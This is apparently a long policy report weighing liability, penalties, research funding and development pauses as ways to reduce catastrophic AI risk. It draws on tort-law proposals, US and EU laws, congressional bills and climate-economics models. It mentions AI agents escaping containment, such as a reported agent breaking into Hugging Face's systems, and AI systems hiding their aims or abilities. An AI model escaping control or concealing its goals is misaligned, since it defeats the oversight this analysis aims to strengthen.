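He accepts that US law isn't ready for this. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he identifies two defects: victims have to prove negligence, and courts can award punitive damages (money on top of what the victim lost) only within tight limits. He would replace negligence with strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. In the magazine *Noema*, he compares frontier AI to keeping wild animals or blasting with dynamite, which can also be abnormally dangerous.

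Strict liability can give developers a much stronger incentive to do safety research than negligence does. Suppose a developer has taken every precaution known in the industry and still expects its agent to do $50 million of damage. For $10 million it could develop a new precaution that would halve the damage. Under negligence law the company pays nothing whether or not it does the research, because it wasn't negligent. Under strict liability it pays for the damage, so the research saves it $25 million. Courts can find a company negligent for failing to test a product, but a victim would find it much harder to prove that the company should have invented something.

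#### Charging for near misses

Strict liability stops working when the damage is greater than the company can pay, or when everyone is dead and no one can sue. Weil's example in *Noema* is an AI system that kills a million people. Compensation on that scale would bankrupt the company and exhaust any plausible insurance policy, so the company has no financial reason to care whether the system kills one million people or ten million.

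In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes making developers pay for catastrophic risk before a catastrophe happens. When a system causes a smaller accident that is related to a possible catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages for the catastrophe that didn't happen. The aim, he explains in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, is for developers to expect to pay roughly as much as the harm they expect to cause.

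With invented numbers, a court might work out the damages like this:

1. Releasing the system carried a 1 in 100,000 chance of a disaster costing $10 trillion. The expected harm is $100 million.
2. The same weakness had a 1 in 10 chance of causing a small accident. For example, an agent might copy itself onto outside servers and do $5 million of damage before engineers stopped it.
3. The small accident happens. The court divides $100 million by the 1 in 10 chance and adds $1 billion to the $5 million.

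Before release, the developer faces a 10 percent chance of paying $1 billion, an expected cost of $100 million. It therefore has a reason to spend up to $100 million on removing the risk of disaster, even though it could never have paid for the damage a disaster would cause.

Weil wants the award for a small accident to depend on how much preventing it would also reduce the large risk. If an agent escaping and an agent insulting customers each have a 1 in 10 chance of happening, and escapes account for 90 percent of the link to the disaster, an escape would bring $900 million in punitive damages and an insult at most $100 million. Someone would have to estimate that link, and Weil thinks this would create demand for technical safety researchers to study how small failures lead to large ones.

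The weak point is the estimate of 1 in 100,000. If the chance were 1 in 10,000, the award would be $10 billion, and no court can reliably tell the two apart. US constitutional law would probably limit the award too. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive damages awards of more than nine times the victim's compensation would be acceptable. The award in the example is 200 times the compensation. At nine times, the court could add only $45 million, and the developer's expected payment for the disaster would fall from $100 million to $4.5 million.

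The company must also be able to pay the $1 billion. By February 2026, Weil's framework included compulsory insurance that increases with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities, according to Harvard College (2026), which hosted a talk by him. A lab with few assets has little to lose in court, but it would have to pay a premium that reflects its risk.

### Penalties for failing to innovate

A liability rule makes a company pay when its product does harm, but Kapczynski and Ian Ayres, also at Yale, consider penalizing a company for failing to invent something. Their *Appendix to Innovation Sticks* accompanies a 2015 law review article that, according to its subtitle, makes only a "limited case" for such penalties.

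Ayres and Kapczynski's main example is the US fuel-economy programme, in which carmakers pay a penalty if the cars they sell fall short of an average mileage that rises over time. Regulators have long seen these standards as technology forcing, which means that no existing technology meets them, so firms have to invent one. Ayres and Kapczynski also sketch a penalty based on road deaths. They compared manufacturers by deaths per 100,000 registered vehicles from 2000 to 2011, adjusting for where the cars were driven. Kapczynski writes that such penalties could cut US road deaths by up to 20 percent.

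In *Innovation Sticks*, Ian Ayres and Amy Kapczynski argue that penalties can work better than grants and prizes, but only in some circumstances. Kapczynski's post gives some of the conditions. William Fisher of Harvard Law School quotes and disputes others in his reply to the article, *Regulating Innovation* (2016). AI safety meets some of these conditions better than others.

| Condition | Does it hold for AI safety? |
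|---|---|
| Much of the harm falls on outsiders. | Yes for catastrophes and cyberattacks, less so for faults that drive customers away. |
| The government can identify the potential innovators. | Yes for frontier developers, which are few and need huge data centres. No for the universities and small groups that also produce safety ideas. |
| The government knows what compliance costs, and it costs each company about the same. | No. Nobody knows the cost of solving an unsolved problem, and developers differ greatly in size. |
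| The government can define the limits of good performance. | Partly. Inspectors can count leaked passwords, but they have no agreed measure of whether a model has the right aims. |
| Companies will stay in the industry without payment for their research. | Probably for the richest developers, but not for every startup. |

The condition about costs matters because the government gets no invention if it guesses too low and may fine companies for failing to do the impossible if it guesses too high. Fisher thinks Ayres and Kapczynski worry too much about this. He and Talha Syed have proposed requiring drug companies to reach a minimum score each year to sell in the United States. The score would be the health benefit of a company's products divided by its revenue. A company that fell short could buy credits from one that did better, so the government wouldn't need to know anybody's costs. It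 also wouldn't have to search for innovators, because they would come forward to get access to a market with about 40 percent of world drug sales.

Market access would work for AI too, since few developers would give up American or European customers. Credits are less promising. Fisher can measure health benefits in years of healthy life, a unit he calls far from perfect, but AI safety has no such unit. Credits also let one company's care offset another's carelessness. That is reasonable for drugs, where the benefits add up across patients. But if one lab releases a model that can help build a bioweapon, another lab's excellent safeguards don't protect anyone from it. Fisher is also defending one untested proposal with another, so his example doesn't prove that the conditions are unnecessary.

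The last condition may be easier to meet than it looks. A penalty can't repay a company for an invention that its rivals copy, but Kapczynski thinks the standard theory exaggerates this problem, and Fisher lists things that reduce it, including secrecy, charitable funding and researchers' desire for prestige. Safety research has charitable funders and many people who work on it because they are worried about AI. These advantages help least with the most expensive projects, where a company has to commit many chips without knowing whether it will get a result.

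Fisher also argues that penalties can be politically feasible. In 2011 the Obama administration announced that cars would have to average 54.5 miles per gallon by 2025. Thirteen carmakers, which sold over 90 percent of the vehicles in the United States, supported the announcement. Fisher suspects that some of them were publicly backing rules they would have preferred to avoid, but officials had worked closely with the companies and presented the standard as a joint achievement, which probably made it easier to accept.

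### What the law penalizes now

The AI penalties that legislators have passed mostly punish a company for failing to write something down, report it or do what it promised, unlike a fuel-economy standard, which penalizes carmakers for missing a measured performance target.

| Law | What brings a penalty | Maximum | What it punishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models | Missing documentation, refusing inspectors access, or failing to test for and reduce serious risks | 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Paperwork and poor safety practice |
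| California's SB 53 | Failing to publish a safety framework or follow it, failing to report a serious incident, or misleading the public about catastrophic risk | $1 million per violation | Paperwork and broken promises |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | Similar failures to plan, disclose and report | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Mainly paperwork |
| Ordinary US negligence law | Injuring someone through carelessness | Whatever a court awards | Harm |

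The EU's AI Act comes closest to rewarding technical progress. The European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. Providers of the most powerful models have to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods and reduce the serious risks they find. The Act sets no pass mark, but the standard for adequate testing should rise as researchers publish better tests. That gives companies a reason to adopt new methods but a weaker reason to invent them, since a company that publishes a stricter test may have to pass it.

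California's SB 53 penalizes a large developer for breaking its own safety framework, so a company can lower its risk of a penalty by promising less. The law is still useful because outsiders can read and compare the frameworks, and officials learn about incidents they might otherwise miss. But a developer that published a weak framework, followed it and reported a disaster on time would owe nothing under SB 53, and the victims would have to sue for compensation.

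The state laws may not last in their present form. The Hoover Institution (2026) counts about 370 AI measures introduced in state legislatures in 2026, and notes that a presidential order of December 2025 is intended to override state regulation of AI.

#### Fines and revenue

A fine also has to be large enough for a company to notice. For a developer with revenue of $50 billion a year, California's maximum fine of $1 million is about ten minutes of revenue, and New York's $3 million is about half an hour.

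Three percent of $50 billion is $1.5 billion, or 11 days of revenue. The real ceiling for a fast-growing company would be lower, because the EU uses turnover from the previous financial year. A board would take a $1.5 billion fine seriously. It would be less concerned about $1 million, although an investigation can uncover several violations and the publicity may hurt more than the fine. In the earlier example, a developer saved $25 million a year by leaving out a safety check, and a single $1 million fine would not persuade it to add the check.

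### Hidden incidents and untraceable harm

Larger penalties give companies more reason to hide what went wrong. Under Weil's scheme, the company whose agent escaped would owe about $1 billion if it reported the accident. If outsiders had a 30 percent chance of finding out anyway, and the fine for concealment were $1 million, keeping quiet would cost the company about $300 million on average, much less than reporting. To make reporting cheaper, the fine for concealment would have to be more than $2.3 billion. Rules that protect employees who report incidents would help by raising the chance of discovery.

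A company might also prevent small accidents without preventing a large one. Weil concedes in the discussion under his post on tort law that liability could give developers a strong incentive to eliminate warning shots while doing little about catastrophic risk. He therefore wants damages to depend heavily on the link between the small accidents and the catastrophic risk. This only partly solves the problem, because a developer might train an agent to avoid only the escapes that people would notice, and courts can't award damages for accidents they don't know about.

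On the Institute for Law & AI's blog, Weil accepts that liability has trouble with a risk that is too large to insure and unlikely to produce a near miss before a catastrophe. He also thinks it would be neither fair nor practical to hold a lab liable for what its competitors do, even though its advances may lead them to hurry and take less care. A tax could in principle cover both situations because it doesn't depend on an accident, but officials would need some way to measure the risk beforehand.

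Under strict liability, victims don't have to prove that a developer was careless, but they still have to prove that its system caused the harm. If criminals break into a hospital's computers with the help of an AI model, the hospital may never learn which model they used, or whether they could have broken in without it. If courts can trace only a quarter of the harm, the developer pays for only a quarter of it. Multiplying each award by four would restore the incentive on average, but the same limits on punitive damages would apply. Requiring developers to keep records of how people use their models would make harm easier to trace, though not for models that anyone can download and run privately.

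Penalties can also move money into compliance. A company that faces a fine for a missing report will hire people to write reports, and may take them from teams that could have been doing research. This is most likely under laws that punish paperwork failures, because a well-written document satisfies them whether or not the model is any safer. Under strict liability, a good report doesn't reduce the damages, so the company has a strong reason to work on the model itself but little reason to publish what it learns. SB 53 requires a company to describe how it manages its risks, but that description need not be detailed enough for a competitor to copy its best technique.

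## The case for slowing or banning development

Grants and penalties both take time to work. Researchers have to win the money, do the research and persuade developers to use it, and a court can't award damages until something has gone wrong. If companies build systems they can't control before these policies take effect, even well-designed ones will come too late. Some people conclude that governments have to slow or pause AI development, or ban the most dangerous kinds.

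Shortly after the November 2026 elections, Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, argued that AI development should slow while models are around human level, so that companies have time to test how their models behave, check the models' work and improve alignment methods. He thinks that without this time, companies will more likely than not build superintelligence (AI that far outperforms people) with the wrong aims and the ability to hide them. He also points to evidence that companies could fully automate AI research as soon as 2027. A safety project that started that year could easily finish too late.

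In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would permanently ban the development and deployment of superintelligence. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, other advanced development would stop until a new federal regulator had rules in place. In their press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, Sanders compares the companies to a driver racing towards a cliff, who needs to brake and not just ease off the accelerator.

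A slowdown helps if researchers can solve the problem given more time. A permanent ban makes most sense if they may never solve it.

### If the problem has no solution

Nobody knows whether there is a reliable way to control a system much smarter than the people who built it. If there isn't one, grants will pay for failed attempts, fines will punish companies for not doing the impossible, and the only protection is not to build the system.

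Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 60 percent chance that the AI safety problem has a solution. Even a research programme that always found an existing solution in time would leave a 40 percent chance of failure, which more funding couldn't reduce. A ban could reduce that risk if everybody obeyed it, but people would also give up whatever a safe superintelligence might have done for them.

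Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, who thinks an existential catastrophe is the most likely outcome of the current path. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, thinks superintelligence could go either extremely right or extremely wrong. Both statements are reasons for caution, but neither shows that the problem is insoluble. It is hard to say what would show that, short of a mathematical proof, because researchers also fail for years at hard problems they eventually solve.

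A permanent ban would also weaken the incentive to find out how to control superintelligence. A company that succeeded couldn't sell a superintelligent model, so it would have little commercial reason to try. A halt that ends when a developer meets a safety standard strengthens the incentive. If a finished model would earn its developer $1 billion a month, the developer would pay up to $3 billion for a technique that got the model approved three months sooner.

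The temporary pause in Sanders and Casar's bill would end when the regulator had its rules ready, so developers could not end it early by making a discovery. After the pause, developers would need federal approval to deploy advanced systems, which would restore their incentive to do safety research on everything short of superintelligence. The press release lists no research grants, so work on controlling superintelligence would depend on charities, universities and other government programmes.

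### Time against people

The claim that a slowdown makes research money go further depends on how time and people combine. Suppose safety progress grows in proportion to the time available, but only to the square root of the number of researchers:

progress = time × √researchers

If 1,000 researchers have three years before dangerous systems arrive, doubling the time to six years doubles their progress, while doubling the staff to 2,000 multiplies it by √2, or about 1.4. To double progress by hiring instead, a funder would need to quadruple the staff to 4,000, because √4 is 2.

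The longer route also costs less in wages. Employing 1,000 people for six years costs 6,000 years of salary, while employing 4,000 people for three years costs 12,000. A funder who could afford only 3,000 years of salary could employ 1,000 people for three years or 500 people for six. The smaller team would make about 1.4 times as much progress for the same money.

Extra staff will probably bring diminishing returns, because researchers who start at the same time often chase the same idea and some experiments can't begin until earlier ones finish. Economists who model growth often allow for duplicated work by giving the number of researchers an exponent below one. The square root is an exponent of one half, a convenient value in that range that wasn't measured from AI safety research. The result is very sensitive to the exponent chosen.

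| Exponent on the number of researchers | Progress from doubling the staff | Staff needed to match a doubling of time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.19 times | 16 times |
| 0.5 (the square root) | 1.41 times | 4 times |
| 0.75 | 1.68 times | 2.5 times |
| 1 | 2 times | 2 times |

The square-root rule for sampling error wouldn't justify the argument. A pollster who interviews four times as many people halves the margin of error, whether four interviewers take a week or one takes four weeks. If safety research worked like that, doubling the time would be worth no more than doubling the staff.

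A better justification is that some work has to happen in order. Suppose a third of a project cannot be sped up, and the rest can be divided perfectly among the staff. Four times as many people would finish in half the time, as the square-root rule predicts. But 16 times as many would work only about 2.7 times as fast, where the rule predicts four, and no team, however large, could work more than three times as fast. If safety research is like this, the rule understates the value of time for a very large programme.

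The assumption about time is also questionable. Researchers tend to solve easier problems first, so the second three years may produce less than the first. If doubling the time multiplied progress by only 1.4, it would have no advantage over doubling the staff.

Even if the formula is right, governments could still have reason to prefer research funding to a slowdown, because AI safety is still a small field. Fox's proposed fund would raise alignment spending about tenfold, to roughly $4 billion a year. If the number of researchers also grew tenfold, progress would increase by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. Getting the same gain from time alone would mean stretching three years to nine and a half. A few billion dollars a year is very little compared with the cost of delaying the whole AI industry by more than six years.

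Ten times the money may not pay for ten times as many researchers, which weakens that comparison. Researchers take years to train, and if AI companies and charities bid for the same few hundred experts, much of the money will go into higher salaries. A slowdown helps with this too, because it gives universities time to train people.

### What researchers could do during a halt

Some safety research needs the newest models. Researchers can't fully test a method for catching an AI system that hides its abilities until they have a system capable of hiding them. If half of safety work depended on models that no one could build during a halt, doubling the time would multiply progress by 1.5 instead of 2. A funder could match that with 2.25 times the staff, instead of the four times needed to match a doubling of progress. A halt would also freeze the abilities of the AI systems that now help with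 safety research.

The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 supports arguments both for and against halting development. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent escaped from a closed test environment and broke into outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software. Existing models clearly have failures that researchers don't yet know how to prevent, so safety researchers would still have work to do during a halt. But the agent was using an advanced internal prototype, and OpenAI might not have discovered this failure so soon if it had stopped building new models the year before.

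A halt could also free chips for safety research. In Gan's illustrative split, a developer gives 50 percent of its computing power to capability research and 5 percent to safety. If a halt ended the capability work and only a tenth of the freed chips went to safety, the safety team's share would double. But a company might well prefer to use all the freed chips to serve customers, and if investors lost interest during a long halt, it could cut its safety team along with everything else. Whether a halt speeds up safety research therefore depends a lot on whether someone pays for that research during the halt.

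### Rivals that keep going

If one country stops and others don't, a less careful developer may end up with the world's most advanced AI. Suppose American companies are a year ahead of their foreign rivals. A six-month halt would halve that lead, and a two-year halt would put them a year behind. Abiri's argument that safety oversight makes a country more secure doesn't fully answer this, because a halt deliberately delays development, while many safety rules don't.

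Companies within one country face the same problem, but a law can solve it by binding them all. Senator Adam Schiff of California argues in MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight* that a company that puts safety first risks falling behind, so voluntary promises are hard to keep. He also wants oversight that doesn't weaken the country's ability to compete with China, which suggests he wouldn't support a long halt by the United States alone.

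Sanders and Casar's answer is to make a worldwide ban the aim of American foreign policy, using treaties, cooperation with allies, and export controls on the technology that rivals need. But their domestic ban would take effect without a treaty. More than 1,300 employees of major AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement. According to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Would Task NIST With Tracking Self-Improving AI*, it asked governments to support an international effort to manage automated AI development. An international effort largely avoids the objection if the countries involved can check on one another.

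The size of the American lead also depends on how rivals keep up. Wiblin thinks it entirely possible that the Chinese government is stealing trained models from American companies. A rival that relies on stolen models can't get far ahead of the companies it steals from, so slowing those companies would slow the rival too. He also thinks stricter controls on chip exports would strengthen America's position in any treaty negotiation. Export controls would make a short halt less risky by lengthening the American companies' lead, but they wouldn't make a permanent halt safe.

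### What the bills would do

Several bills and drafts in Congress would restrict AI development, and they differ mainly in what triggers the restriction. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), an issue of the AI newsletter *Transformer*, compares three from late 2026: the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and a revised FRONTIER Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

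| Bill and sponsors | What it would limit | Who would check the models |
|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders and Casar) | All superintelligence permanently, and other advanced development until the rules are ready | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft (Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy) | Use or release of models that miss government safety standards, and possibly the pace of development | Government evaluators working inside the companies |
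| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Release of advanced models without a licence | Independent organisations |
| FRONTIER Act, revised (Trahan) | Models the government finds too dangerous, with no binding federal safety standards | Independent organisations |

Sanders and Casar's bill has the harshest penalties. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies could be forced to dissolve, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026). The pause would cover systems trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, according to Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban as Democrats Prepare to Take Control* (2026). Researchers could still train smaller models for experiments.

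The scope of the permanent ban is less clear. The sponsors' summary defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists other criteria, including the ability to break into secured systems and to keep running when someone tries to shut the system down. If meeting any one of these criteria were enough, the models that broke into Hugging Face might already qualify as superintelligence.

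The SAFE draft comes closest to putting into law the argument for giving safety researchers more time rather than adding more researchers. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing office, limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities or how many resources the company puts into developing them. If dangerous systems were three years away and a limit halved the pace of development, researchers would have six years. Limits on inputs such as computing power would be easier to enforce than limits on capabilities, because inspectors can count chips more reliably than they can measure what a model can do.

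CAISI could also require meaningful human oversight of AI research, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated research. The draft would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, so it combines a limit on development with the kind of penalty Weil favours.

Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a licence to release a model, so a company's own researchers could keep studying its newest model while they tried to make it safe enough to sell. This mostly avoids stalling research. But a release licence wouldn't have prevented the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI hadn't released the prototype that its agent used. The SAFE draft also requires testing before a company uses a model internally, which addresses more of the danger but makes researchers wait longer.

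Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act began as a bipartisan bill with Representative Jay Obernolte, who hasn't formally joined the new version. The July text allowed the Commerce Secretary to suspend development when it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, defined as one involving death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident (Rep. Lori Trahan's office, 2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the revision adds disclosure and audits for AI systems that help build their successors. An emergency power to suspend development may stop a disaster, but it gives researchers extra time only if officials recognize the danger early.

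Other proposals are narrower:

- Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would make developers submit models trained with more than 10^26 operations for government testing before release. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* says violators would face steep daily fines.
- The AI Kill Switch Act, from Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require developers to be able to shut their systems down, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain catastrophes.
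- Ro Khanna plans a bill to prohibit self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist, with criminal penalties for employees who disable safety controls.
- A bill Sanders introduced in March 2026, in the text printed by the U.S. Senate (2026), would stop construction of new data centres until Congress passed an AI safety law.

Little of this legislation pays for research. The draft from which the FRONTIER Act came would have authorized $100 million a year for CAISI, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. That equals Fox's estimate for all government AI safety institutes in early 2025. CAISI could use the money to develop better tests, but it is a testing office and does not give grants for new safety techniques.

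### Whether only rewards can pass

Eyal-Cohen and Arbel prefer rewards partly because they think American politics has largely ruled out charging developers for risk. The elections of November 2026 weakened that argument. Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats to 44, and will take control of both chambers in January 2027. Any bill the current Congress hasn't passed by then will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

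Public opinion also favours limits. Wiblin cites polling in which four in five Americans, including almost 80 percent of Republicans, want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development. In another question he cites, 67 percent said AI is advancing too quickly and 2 percent said too slowly. Fox objected that few voters cared enough to act on such views. Crowell & Moring cite an exit poll that partly answers him, in which 56 percent called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. But the question combined the two, and Landes attributes local votes against data centres mainly to electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure, so people who vote against data centres don't necessarily want to stop AI research.

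A bill needs 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so the Democrats would need four Republicans. Wiblin thinks they could probably get them for an AI bill, since Hawley and several other Republican senators have pushed for action. Overriding a presidential veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, so even with every Democrat's vote, the bill would need 11 Republican senators and as many as 31 Republican representatives. Wiblin expects that to be very hard without another shock at least as big as the Hugging Face attack, unless the sponsors weaken the bill so much that it does little.

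President Trump called the idea that AI will take over and destroy the world a hoax, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). At the United Nations in September, he said of superintelligence, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in," as Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports.

Trump's administration has restricted AI anyway. In June it used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw public access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, then lifted the controls at the end of the month (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act's licences would in effect formalize what the administration already does. Trump seems to object more to permanent rules than to government power over particular models, so he might not veto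 every restriction.

Companies have also become less opposed to restrictions, though perhaps only to mild ones. In September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a slower pace, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI agreed. But Anthropic's draft bill would do little to slow development in an ordinary year. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the bill would let the government block a model only for a foreseeable, imminent risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to block the model, and no other agency could suspend development.

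Rewards have done slightly better than restrictions in Congress. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that 11 bills from a bipartisan package, which included federal AI research funding, cleared the House Science Committee in July. By mid-September none had reached the House floor, and the FRONTIER Act was still waiting for its first committee hearing. Penalties can also pass in the United States, since California and New York have enacted fines, but this President is probably more likely to sign a research bill than a limit on development.

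Some restrictions may be popular enough to survive a veto. Wiblin thinks Congress could require companies to protect their models from theft before training more powerful ones, because nobody in either party wants China to get the models. This would be a small conditional halt and would give companies a strong reason to improve their security. He also suggests putting money for CAISI into a bill the President can hardly refuse to sign, such as the annual defence bill. Neither measure would provide the years of delay that supporters of a slowdown want.

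Even if a bill passed, it might take effect too late. Hashim and colleagues report that most of the SAFE draft's measures wouldn't take effect for 18 months, though the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. If the President signed the bill in June 2027, most of them would begin in December 2028. On Wiblin's timetable, companies could have automated AI research more than a year before CAISI had the power to limit it.

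## The case for using rewards and penalties together

Governments can both pay for safety research and charge for risk. In the invented example of the data-leak technique, a penalty equal to the outside harm cut the necessary grant from $6 million to $1 million. That example covers a one-off project, but research also builds on earlier research, and climate economists have worked out how this affects the case for taxes and subsidies.

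*The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues, 2012) gives the standard theory. Technical change is "directed" when profits and policy affect which technologies scientists improve, not just how fast technology improves overall.

### Why research follows the leader

In their model, an economy runs on a clean input and a dirty one, such as wind and coal power. In each period, every scientist chooses one of the two, tries to improve a machine used to produce it, and, if successful, keeps the profit for one period. The number of scientists is fixed, so having more of them work on wind means having fewer work on coal.

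Three things determine whether it pays scientists more to improve wind or coal technology. An improvement builds on the existing machine, so it is worth more on a good machine than on a poor one. It also sells better in the sector that employs more people. Finally, price favours the technology that is behind, because its output is scarcer. When buyers can easily switch between wind and coal, the price effect is the weakest of the three, so scientists work on whichever technology is ahead and put it further ahead. Coal starts ahead, so without a policy they all work on coal, and pollution grows until the environment collapses.

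The paper's numerical example tries a low and a high value for how readily buyers switch. With the low one, a scientist compares profits roughly like this:

clean profit ÷ dirty profit = (1 + subsidy) × (1 + tax)³ × (clean quality ÷ dirty quality)^(4/3)

The exponent 3 is that low value of what economists call the elasticity of substitution. The exponent 4/3 comes from that elasticity and the share of income that goes to machines. If clean machines are half as good as dirty ones and there is no policy, clean research earns only 40 percent as much as dirty research, so nobody does it. To change that, a government has to multiply the profit from clean research by about 2.5, and several combinations of rewards and penalties would work.

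| Tax on the dirty input | Subsidy needed on clean research profits |
|---|---|
| None | 152 percent |
| 10 percent | 89 percent |
| 20 percent | 46 percent |
| 36 percent | None |

Every row moves the scientists, but the rows don't cost society the same. The 36 percent tax pushes people into buying clean power now, while it is still half as good. The subsidy moves the scientists and mostly leaves today's production alone, but for the same reason it does little about the coal plants already running. The best policy therefore sets the tax according to the damage that pollution does and uses the subsidy to move research the rest of the way. (It also subsidizes machines in general, because their makers charge monopoly prices.)

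In one of Acemoglu and colleagues' calculations, a government that used only the tax would have to set it 40 times higher at the start than one that also used subsidies. Relying on the tax alone causes a loss equivalent to 1 to 3 percent of consumption, depending on the assumptions.

The theory requires one tool for present harm and another for the direction of research. The second tool doesn't have to be a reward. In the theory, a tax on the profits of dirty machines would redirect scientists just as well as a subsidy to clean research, because scientists respond only to the difference between what clean and dirty research earn them.

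### Delay, and when support can end

While the subsidy lasts, clean technology improves and dirty technology does not. At the model's growth rate of 2 percent a year, clean machines that start half as good as dirty ones need about 35 years to catch up. After that, clean research pays for itself and the government can stop subsidizing it.

If the government waits ten years, dirty machines improve by another 22 percent. Clean machines then take about 45 years to catch up, and without a tax the initial subsidy has to be about 228 percent. The estimated cost of a ten-year delay ranges from 0.04 to 8.5 percent of consumption. It is highest when buyers switch easily and when people in the distant future count almost as much in the calculation as people today.

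Temporary support is enough only if clean and dirty inputs are close substitutes. With weaker substitution, scientists still move to clean research, but the use of dirty inputs keeps growing, so the government has to restrain their use permanently. If the economy needs both inputs together, only ending growth prevents the disaster.

### The measured cost of using one tool

In *Transition to Clean Technology* (2014), Acemoglu, Akcigit and colleagues fitted a more detailed model to data on American energy firms from 1975 to 2004. In the version published in 2016, the best research subsidy is very high for the first few decades and then shrinks. The best carbon tax starts very low, climbs for about 130 years to almost 90 percent, and is back at zero by about year 180. The tax comes later partly because it does less damage to the economy once people have good clean power to switch to.

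| Policy | Loss compared with the best mix, as a share of consumption |
|---|---|
| Carbon tax only | 1.9 percent |
| Best mix, started 50 years late | 1.7 percent |
| Constant 63 percent subsidy and 13 percent tax | 1 percent |
| 43 percent subsidy (the US level) and 23 percent tax | 1.2 percent |
| 43 percent subsidy, no tax | Close to 100 percent |

A 1.9 percent loss would cost a household that spends $50,000 a year about $950 annually. If the tax is the only tool, its rate eventually passes 300 percent. A simple, fixed combination does almost as well as the ideal one, which is encouraging because no legislature will follow the 180-year schedule that the ideal one requires.

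The last row isn't a fair test of subsidies, because 43 percent is too little to redirect research without a tax. The economist Derek Lemoine compares each tool on its own in a different model and finds that a clean research subsidy is worth more than an emissions tax unless climate change is especially damaging or governments can't act soon. The ranking can also reverse in models that include the economy outside energy. If advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, Lemoine's exception for severe damage may well apply, which would favour the penalty.

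The 2016 estimates also leave out tipping points, beyond which damage suddenly becomes much worse. When the researchers assumed carbon was five times as harmful, the cost of a 50-year delay rose from 1.7 to about 12.5 percent. Many of the feared AI disasters are tipping points, so the low cost of delay in the table is a poor guide to the cost of delay in AI.

### When safety and capability share a model

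A safety technique usually makes an AI model less dangerous rather than replacing it as a wind farm can replace a coal plant. Acemoglu and colleagues consider a similar case in a variant of their theory, where there is only one kind of machine and scientists make it either more productive or less polluting. Cleaner machines never drive out dirty ones, so the subsidy has to be permanent, and it slows growth by drawing scientists away from productivity. The best policy still combines a tax with a subsidy as long as patents expire or other researchers can learn from an invention, and safety research easily meets that condition.

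Suppose an AI model's total risk is its capability multiplied by its risk per unit of capability. If capability doubles every year and safety research halves the risk per unit every year, total risk stays level. If the funder leaves after three years and the research stops, total risk doubles the following year. Customers eventually pay for further progress in clean energy, but they have little reason to pay for a safety technique that protects only outsiders. To keep risk from rising, either the funding has to continue or a lasting penalty has to give developers their own reason to continue the research.

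Some safety research is more like wind power. The AI systems with mathematical safety guarantees that Trout describes would be separate products competing with today's language models. They start far behind, and the industry's tools and trained staff are suited to language models. Nobody knows whether these systems could do the same jobs, but if they could, they would need a subsidy only until they caught up.

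The assumption of a fixed number of scientists fits AI fairly well in the short run. A grant that moves an expert from capability research to safety research speeds up safety research and also slows down capability research, an effect that can't be seen from safety spending alone. This shift of researchers is the main reason for the subsidy in *Transition to Clean Technology*. If carbon did no harm, there would be no reason in the model to subsidize research.

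Knowledge probably transfers more easily between safety and capability research than between wind and coal power. The essay *Alignment can be the ‘clean energy’ of AI* argues that alignment techniques can even make models more capable. If so, developers have a reason to pay for some alignment research themselves. But a grant for that research would also speed up capability progress, which strengthens the case for a penalty as well.

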